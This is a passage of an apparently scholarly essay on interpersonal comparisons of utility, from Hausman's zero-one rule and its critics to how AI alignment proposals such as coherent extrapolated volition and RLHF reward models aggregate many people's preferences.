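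Cardinal utilities help only if they are bounded. If Ira's and Jill's utilities have no upper or lower limits, every option is infinitely far from the top and bottom of both scales. If each scale has both limits, the formula above gives the fraction of the way up that an option lies.

Hausman denies that Jill's worst option could be worse for her than Ira's is for him. At the bottom of a ranking, he argues, none of a person's preferences about how to rank the options are satisfied, so neither Ira nor Jill can have more satisfaction than the other. To insist that Jill is lower is to use some other notion of welfare. He also supposes that Jill's preferences become identical to Ira's while she stays at the bottom and her welfare, considered on its own, remains the same. She and Ira now have the same ranking and the same place in it, so they must be equally well off. If she had been worse off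 than Ira before, her welfare must have risen, which contradicts the supposition that it stayed the same.

The argument from change assumes that Jill's welfare stays the same when she moves from one bottom to another. Someone who thinks some bottoms are lower than others would deny this. But Hausman's point was that a person who equates welfare with satisfied preferences has no obvious way to explain the difference.

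If Hausman is right, the preference-satisfaction theory provides a better answer to Robbins's visitor than Robbins did. Under the zero-one rule, the visitor's claim about his caste is false, because nobody can be more than fully satisfied.

### The objections and Hausman's use of them

The rule had critics long before 1995. Hausman agrees with much of what they found implausible, but he blames the preference-satisfaction theory for it.

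The economist Peter Hammond objected that the rule rewards greed. Suppose a man with modest tastes reaches 90 per cent of his maximum on £20,000 a year, while a greedy man needs £2 million. Under a policy that brings both to 90 per cent, the greedy man gets a hundred times as much money, yet by the rule the two are equally well off. Hausman agrees that this is unfair. But both men have 90 per cent of what they want, so someone who thinks the greedy man has been favoured must be judging welfare by something other than how fully each man's wants are met.

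Amartya Sen asked why we should equalise the range when we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make all their utilities add up to 1. On this alternative, Ann's best option is worth 1/1.6, or 0.625, and Ben's 1/1.5, or about 0.667. If both get their best option, each has everything they want, yet Ben comes out ahead because of the value he puts on an option he did not get. This supports Hausman's reply that the alternative does not measure how far people's preferences are satisfied. Sen also thought that some people have a lower capacity for satisfaction, which the zero-one rule ignores. Hausman answers that this worry makes sense only if utility is more than a place in a ranking.

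John Rawls argued that the rule would encourage a society to teach people simple, easily satisfied desires. Hausman suspects that the phrase "easily satisfied" brings in the idea of satisfaction as a feeling. Still, he accepts that people with modest desires count as better off under the rule, and he treats this as an objection to the preference-satisfaction theory.

James Griffin, another philosopher, called the rule "just false", because people do not all reach the same peaks and valleys. Hausman replies that comparing the heights of two peaks requires a measure of height, and preferences supply only a position in each person's ranking. Grilo gives a more extreme case in the discussion below the summary. If a bacterium has preferences, the rule counts its move from worst to best as a gain as large as a human being's. One commenter answered that this matters only if bacteria have morally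 relevant preferences, but the same problem arises for any animal that has them.

The philosopher Julius Sensat offered an analogy with temperature. The chemists in his example have no common thermometer, so they measure how far each liquid has risen from its freezing point toward its boiling point. At 20°C, water is a fifth of the way up, and ethanol, which freezes at about −114°C and boils at about 78°C, is seven tenths of the way up. The chemists would call the ethanol hotter, although the two liquids are at the same temperature. Hausman says that the ethanol *is* hotter in the chemists' sense, and that they need a better concept of heat. He thinks people who equate welfare with satisfied preferences likewise need a better concept of welfare.

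Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, presses the objection about feelings with a case in which John and Sevilla each have the option they would choose above all others, but John is depressed and Sevilla is happy. The rule ranks them as equally well off. A defender could reply that John would surely prefer the same life without the depression, so he does not have his top option. This reply works only if the options include states of mind. But then we need to know whether John is depressed before we can say which option he has, so we again face Robbins's problem of observing other minds.

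Hausman considers the view that only rational and informed preferences count. This view weakens some of the objections, because people may not remain extremely greedy or extremely modest after reflection. But Griffin's point about peaks and valleys applies equally to informed preferences. Hausman also doubts that many people's actual preferences come close to having a bounded cardinal scale. If they don't, even the zero-one rule is unavailable, and the theory permits hardly any comparisons.

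### Weintraub's reply

A year later, in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Weintraub (1996) argued that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare satisfied preferences. She also questioned his premise that a theory of welfare is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons. If that premise is correct, she argued, it also undermines other plausible accounts of the good.

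If, as Robbins argued, nobody can compare A's pleasure with B's, then Hausman's premise also threatens the theory that welfare consists in pleasure. Hausman could answer that there may be a fact about how pleasures compare even if we cannot measure it, whereas he found no further fact about preferences to measure.

The claim that the rule is the *only* one open to the theory can also be challenged over the middle of the scale. Hausman's arguments about the top and bottom show at most that the endpoints are equal. They do not show that Ann's 0.6 for Y is the extent to which Y satisfies her preferences, so Sen and Weymark's doubt about utilities derived from gambles applies here too. Hausman can reply that a theorist who relies only on preferences has no better way than gambles to measure the middle. That is a good reason to use gambles, but it does not show that they measure satisfaction.

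### Which options set the scale

Suppose someone adds a fourth option, W, worth 0 to Ann and −9 to Ben on his original scale. W is Ben's worst option, and Ann likes no option less. Ben's utilities now run from −9 to 1, so the rule adds 9 to each one and divides the result by 10.

| | X | Y | Z | W | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Ben, original scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −9 | |
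| Ben, zero-one rule | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | |
| Sum under the zero-one rule | 1.9 | 1.55 | 1 | 0 | X |

The winner changes from Y to X, although nobody would choose W and nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Ben's differences among those three are now a tenth of their former size, so Ann's preference for X over Y outweighs his for Y over X. Any value for W below −0.25 for Ben has the same effect.

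In 1951 Arrow called such a rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this problem, as Gonczarowski and Segev report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026). Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options does not help here, since no gamble over X, Y and Z is as bad for Ben as W. Dhillon and Mertens wanted to apply the rule to a very wide set of options that contains each person's best and worst possibilities, including unavailable ones. If W is already in that set, adding it to the menu makes no difference.

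Hausman's scale is similarly wide. His rule sets 0 and 1 at the worst and best of everything a person has conceived of, not just of the options in the decision at hand. If Ben has already thought of W, his utility for X is 0.9 whether or not W is available. But if he first thinks of W today, his utility for X rises from 0 to 0.9. The rule therefore counts people as better off if they are good at imagining misery and worse off if they are good at imagining bliss. Hausman accepts this consequence and regards it as another objection to the theory, or at least to basing welfare on people's actual preferences.

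Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the effect of W by setting the scale using only options and gambles that are *undominated*, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Z is better than W for Ben and just as good for Ann, so W does not affect the scale and Y keeps the highest sum. They prove that six conditions lead to this scale and to measuring an option's inefficiency by how far its average utility falls below the best available average. By this measure, X and Z are each inefficient by 0.05 and W by 5.05.

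The repair works only for dominated options. If W were worth 1.01 to Ann, it would be her favourite and nothing would dominate it. Ben's scale would then extend down to −9 again, and X would have the highest sum. Including an option that is marginally better for one person and disastrous for another can therefore still change which of two other options has the higher sum.

*Variance normalisation* sets the unit using all of a person's utilities instead of only the highest and lowest. It subtracts the average of a person's utilities from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended it in 2020 as a way of giving everyone an equal say. With the four options weighted equally, Ann's standard deviation is about 0.42 and Ben's is about 4.13. The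 normalised utilities sum to 1.87 for X, 1.05 for Y, −0.25 for Z and −2.67 for W, so X wins again. One of Ann's original units counts 9.7 times as much as one of Ben's, compared with 10 times under the zero-one rule.

The two methods nearly agree here because W is so extreme that it accounts for most of Ben's spread. If the list included more ordinary options, W would affect the variance less but the range just as much. But variance depends on how we count options. Listing Z twice changes both people's standard deviations but not their best and worst options, so variance normalisation violates Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options. Hausman's objection to counting places in an ordinal ranking also applies here.

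### A common unit outside people's preferences

A unit need not come from the ends or the spread of anybody's scale. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, take theirs from a change that we can describe without mentioning preferences, such as giving everyone one more unit of some good. Write φₜ(*x*) for the situation that results from applying *t* units of the change to situation *x*. The change is a common unit for a group if, for every person *i*,

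*u*ᵢ(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*ᵢ(*x*) + *t*

whenever the change is feasible. One unit of the change must therefore raise everybody's utility by one, wherever they start. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities interpersonally comparable if such a unit exists. They show that a planner who compares only gains measured in this unit, and who otherwise satisfies conditions like Arrow's, must add the utilities up.

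Ann and Ben have common units of this kind, even though they rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders. Suppose we start with a gamble over the three options and move some probability to Y, taking 55 per cent of it from X and 45 per cent from Z. For each unit of probability moved, Ann gains 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 and Ben gains 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. If we count this change as one unit for each of them, their original numbers have equal weight. Other mixtures also benefit both but by different amounts, and counting those amounts as equal changes the weights.

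| Share taken from X and Z | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Ben's weight relative to Ann's | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 | Z |
| 55% and 45% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Y |
| 58% and 42% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1/4 | X |

Caradonna and Raines's main result on gambles is about money prizes. Everyone is assumed to prefer more money to less, so they all agree on the best and worst prizes. If the group's preferences are varied enough, the possible units lead to three familiar ways of combining utilities, or to mixtures of them.

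If everybody welcomes a change that moves fixed amounts of probability between prizes, the change gives Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. The weights depend on which prizes gain and lose probability. If all the probability moved goes from the lowest prize to the highest, everyone's range of utility becomes equal, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

The remaining possibility is to raise the chances of every prize except the lowest by the same proportion. This multiplies each person's utility, measured from the lowest prize, by the same factor, so the logarithms of the utilities rise by equal amounts. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities, so the planner maximises the *Nash product*. The ranking depends on the zero but not on anyone's unit, because multiplying Ben's numbers by ten multiplies every option's product by ten. If we measure Ann's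 and Ben's utilities from W, the products are 1 × 9 = 9 for X, 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7 for Y and 0 for Z, so including W favours X here too.

The theorem answers Sen and Weymark's complaint against Harsanyi that nothing distinguishes utilities derived from gambles from the many other numbers that represent the same ranking. For sufficiently varied groups, most of those other numbers have no common unit. Caradonna and Raines claim that a planner can consistently treat one-unit gains as equal, not that the people who gain a unit feel the same benefit. Robbins's visitor could accept that a certain change is one unit for everybody and still insist that his caste gets ten times as much from it. Where several units are possible, Caradonna and Raines write, "additional economic or normative considerations are required" to choose between them. For Ann and Ben, that choice determines whether the planner selects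 X, Y or Z.

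## Combining many people's preferences in AI, 2004–2026

Anyone who designs an AI system to act for many people must also choose a unit for comparing their preferences, unless those people agree about everything that matters. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that people would agree about much more if they understood what they were choosing.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

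Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very advanced AI. The AI would first *extrapolate* what each person would want under better conditions. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes *cohere*, roughly, where many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree.

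Extrapolation requires no interpersonal comparison, because it only replaces each person's preferences with better-informed ones. Choosing what everyone prefers doesn't require one either. If Ann and Ben both prefer one future to another, multiplying Ben's utilities by ten leaves them in agreement. This rule is the Pareto criterion applied to extrapolated preferences, and it doesn't rank two futures if Ann and Ben still disagree about which is better after extrapolation.

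Yudkowsky wrote that when preferences conflict, a "strong, unmuddled preference" of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a "minor, muddled preference" of 60 per cent. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. An AI could detect muddle by examining one mind, but it would have to compare strength across minds. For the 10 per cent to outweigh the 60 per cent on strength alone, each member of the minority must count more than six times as much as each member of the majority, and neither group's own preferences determine that ratio.

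Yudkowsky suggested that a wish counts for more when people support it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Comparing the strength of different people's emotions raises Robbins's problem again. Even if the AI has a complete readout of everyone's brain, such readings provide a common unit only if we assume, as List argued, that the same reading means the same thing in everyone.

Two other rules in the essay make interpersonal comparisons less frequent. Blocking an action takes less agreement than starting one, and an AI that finds humanity's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. But objectors do not get a veto, so the AI must still weigh their wishes against those of supporters.

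Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky had second thoughts, which he added to the essay. He now regarded the rules as provisional and thought they might not belong in the AI's initial program, whose main task would be to find out what procedure humanity wants. The problem of comparing people then recurs in the choice of rule. If Ann's extrapolated self favours the zero-one rule and Ben's favours variance normalisation, the program needs some prior way of weighing their views. Yudkowsky accepted that the process needs a starting point, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum."

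### Coins, scales and bargains

According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later Arbital article on the proposal, the AI should leave alone whatever people do not agree about. It should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, but not interfere with their pizza toppings. But some conflicts have to be settled. If two people can have only one kind of juice between them and no kind suits both, the article suggests flipping a coin.

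Deciding by coin toss does not require a common unit of utility, but it can rule out an option that one person prefers and the other would accept. Suppose a toss between X and Z gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. Ann would rather have Y for certain, which is worth 0.6 to her, and Ben would not mind. These preferences stay the same whatever units each person's utility is measured in.

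The zero-one rule avoids that waste, but it rewards exaggeration if it relies on what people report. Suppose Cal joins Ann and Ben, with utilities of 1 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0 for Z. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are 2 for X, 1.9 for Y and 1 for Z, so Ben gets his worst option. If he claims that Y is as good for him as Z, the total for Y rises to 2.4 and he gets Y. People who expect this will report their middle options as 0 or 1, and the sum then only counts how many people approve of each option. False reports would not affect an AI that read preferences directly from brains, but people could still gain influence by actually coming to see their middle options as equal to their best or worst.

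Bargaining is another possibility. Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each delegate has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions they care about most. A small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could then prevail over a majority that hardly cares. Strength here is relative to a person's other concerns, so someone who cared ten times as much about everything would have no more influence than anyone else.

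The outcome of a bargain also depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate then decides everything. In a 2023 note added to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky endorsed Thomas Cederborg's objection to this fallback. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, that the others would create a heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For each of the 99 per cent, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore let the 1 per cent have all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. This calculation uses only each person's own scale. Bargaining can avoid a common unit, but its result, like that of the Nash product, depends on the choice of zero.

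### Whether an AI should maximise total utility

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that conflicts between people's preferences are manageable. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's reply to the objection that humanity has no single set of values to give a machine. Russell wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences. A "simple utilitarian AI" could then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. A choice that affected only Chinese people would reflect Chinese preferences, and likewise for Americans. A choice that affected both would require trade-offs, as it would if the United Nations made it.

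Russell is right that human institutions face the same trade-offs, but the machine would need a common unit even for choices within one country, because Chinese people also disagree with one another. He offers one constraint on the weights, that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person. Richard Jeffrey recommended this method in 1971, working back from a social ranking we judge to be fair to the comparisons behind it. The judgement rules out some weights and leaves many others. A sum also cannot guarantee that the right to life prevails "every time", as Russell puts it, because if the believers' wish had any positive weight, enough of them would outweigh one victim.

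Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy aggregated preferences. They trace the opposite view in AI research partly to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, and object that utility theory cannot justify the interpersonal comparisons needed to apply the theorem. They accept that some comparisons are reasonable, such as counting one person's severe illness for more than the slight inconvenience to another of wearing the mask that would have prevented it. But they think, as Robbins would have, that this judgement needs a moral justification.

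They also object on practical grounds that planning for all humanity would be computationally intractable for a single AI, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent one. They propose instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, much as road users share traffic rules. People can agree on a rule against dangerous driving without agreeing how much a minute's delay matters to each driver.

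Negotiation makes a complete scale of comparisons unnecessary, but it has the difficulty that Cederborg found in the parliamentary model. What people accept depends on what they could get without an agreement, so a negotiated rule may reflect their power more than their needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and require a fair starting position or, on a stricter view, standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding what is fair or reasonable may involve comparing how much people stand to lose.

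### Training on pairwise choices

Developers of language models combine many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what this procedure does when people disagree. It usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that someone chooses answer *a* over answer *b* is

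1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))),

where *r* is the score. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88 per cent.

A single reward model fitted to a divided population ranks answers by their *Borda scores*. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often must have higher scores. This result assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each answer independently.

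Borda scores depend on which alternatives are in the comparison. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer *a* to *b*, and someone adds a copy of *b* with a typing error, which everyone likes slightly less than *b*. If people always choose what they prefer, *a* wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other two. But *b* wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with *a* and 100 per cent with its copy, an average of 70 per cent, so *b* now scores higher than *a*.

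A more basic problem arises even with two answers. Suppose *a* beats *b* in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, and each person makes only one. At least two kinds of population could produce this result. The table assumes for now that the Bradley–Terry formula gives everyone's utilities in a common unit.

| Population | Share of people | Chance of choosing *a* | Utility of *a* minus utility of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
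| Uniform | 100% | 0.505 | +0.02 |
| Divided: majority | 90% | 0.56 | +0.24 |
| Divided: minority | 10% | 0.01 | −4.60 |

In the uniform population, *a* is better on average by about 0.02. In the divided population, the average difference is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.24, so *b* is better. Both populations produce the same pooled data, so the reward model gives *a* the higher score in both. The zero-one rule would also favour *a* in the divided population if these were the only two options, since 90 people in 100 would gain a full unit from *a* and 10 would lose one. Whether the reward model has made a mistake therefore depends on how we compare gains and losses between the two groups.

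If everyone's utility is measured in a common unit, the mistake can be arbitrarily large. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit from an option and the other 30 per cent lose a larger amount. The option wins more than 51 per cent of comparisons however much the minority loses, because someone who already rejects it 99 times in 100 can hardly reject it more often if their loss is ten times as large. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, the standard method gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable.

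They also prove that majority choices rank options by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Their own method relies on this. In simulations with AI personas based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The method would not help with the divided population above, where utilities are far from symmetrical and most choices favour *a*.

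Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether raters' choices between answers express their own preferences. Developers often ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can judge that without wanting the answer. When raters do this, the scores estimate how well answers meet a standard, and averaging them does not add up anyone's welfare.

### How much utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly such methods can do if the aim is to maximise average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, though nobody's need fill the whole range as the zero-one rule requires. Person *i* chooses *a* over *b* with probability

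1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *u*ᵢ(*b*)))).

The number *β* is the same for everyone. When it is large, people nearly always choose the option with the higher utility, and when it is close to 0, they choose almost at random.

A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2 when *β* is large. Without a limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour, standard training has a distortion of at least about *β* and at most a multiple of *β*². Developers usually set such a limit, and its distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*.

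The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population like the divided one above. Suppose people choose their worst possible option over their best in 1 per cent of comparisons, which makes *β* about 4.6. About 2.3 per cent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. Everyone else gives the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. Choices between any two answers then split evenly, so the special answer cannot be identified from the data. Its average utility is about 0.023, compared with about 0.0098 for each of the others. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably miss the special one and achieve less than half of the available utility. For this *β*, the exact bound on the ratio of available to achieved utility is 2.34.

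### The comparison hidden in a shared *β*

These results require a common unit of utility, which comes from assuming that everyone has the same *β*. Only the product of *β* and a difference in utility affects the probability of a choice. If we double Ben's utilities and halve his *β*, he makes every choice with the same probability as before.

With Ann's and Ben's original utilities and *β* set at 1 for both, Y wins about 51 per cent of comparisons against each of X and Z, so it has the highest Borda score and the highest sum of utilities. Doubling Ben's utilities to 0, 1 and 2 and halving his *β* leaves the choices unchanged, but Z then has the highest sum.

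| | *β* for Ann | *β* for Ben | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Sum for Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared *β* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Y |
| Ben's utilities doubled | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | Z |
| Ann's utilities halved | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | Z |

The last row shows that requiring utilities to lie between 0 and 1 does not solve the problem.

Assuming that everyone has the same *β* implies that two people who choose between two options with equal consistency have equally much at stake. A careless rater with strong feelings then looks the same as a careful rater with weak ones. This is List's assumption of equal conversion, with consistency of choice as the observable sign instead of smiles or brain activity. Robbins's visitor could accept all the data and still claim that his caste has ten times the utility and a tenth of the *β*. Aouad and colleagues make the same assumption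 by fixing the amount of noise at 1 for everyone.

Economists who study consumers have a similar problem. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, note that purchases do not determine average utility without assumptions about interpersonal comparisons. Economists often instead calculate how much money each consumer could give up after a price change and be no worse off than before, then average the amounts. This treats a pound as worth the same to rich and poor, which is as much an assumption as the one Robbins attacked. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend using the median rather than the average. The median does not require comparing strengths of preference, but it does not reflect how badly the worst-affected consumers do.

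### What richer questions can recover

Asking each person more than one question can distinguish some populations that single comparisons cannot. If everyone in the 50.5 per cent example answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent, about 50 per cent of people in the uniform population give the same answer both times. About 55 per cent do in the divided population, because the minority almost always chooses *b*. In practice people may remember their first answer, so researchers would do better to ask about different pairs.

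Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people a population contains and in what proportions. They also report that asking people to choose the best of three options can reveal almost as much. The time someone takes to choose may indicate how strong the preference is.

None of this separates *β* from utility. Repeated questions can show that a tenth of the population chooses *b* 99 times in 100, but not whether those people care a lot or are just unusually consistent. Response times have the same limitation, since some people decide faster than others whatever is at stake. Gambles do not help either, since they leave the unit of Ben's utility arbitrary.

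### Maximal lotteries

A method called *maximal lotteries* uses only the share of people who prefer each option to each other option. If one option beats every other in a pairwise vote, the method selects it. Otherwise it selects a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats on average when we draw an option from each and count the votes between them.

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 60 per cent prefer *b* to *c*, and 65 per cent prefer *c* to *a*. Each option loses to another, so no single winner is stable. The maximal lottery selects *a* with probability 1/3, *b* with probability 1/2 and *c* with probability 1/6. Against *a*, for example, *b* loses by 10 percentage points and *c* wins by 30. Weighted by their probabilities, these margins cancel, as do those against *b* and *c*.

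The copy of *b* with a typing error does not affect the method, because *a* still beats both versions. Developers can apply the method to language models through *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is about *β*/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The guarantee still holds when developers require the model to stay close to its original behaviour, provided the rival models meet the same requirement.

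With only two answers, a maximal lottery follows the majority, so it selects *a* in both the uniform and the divided population. People who adopt it as a fair way of voting don't need *β*, but those who adopt it because it limits the loss of average utility are assuming that *β* is the same for everyone.
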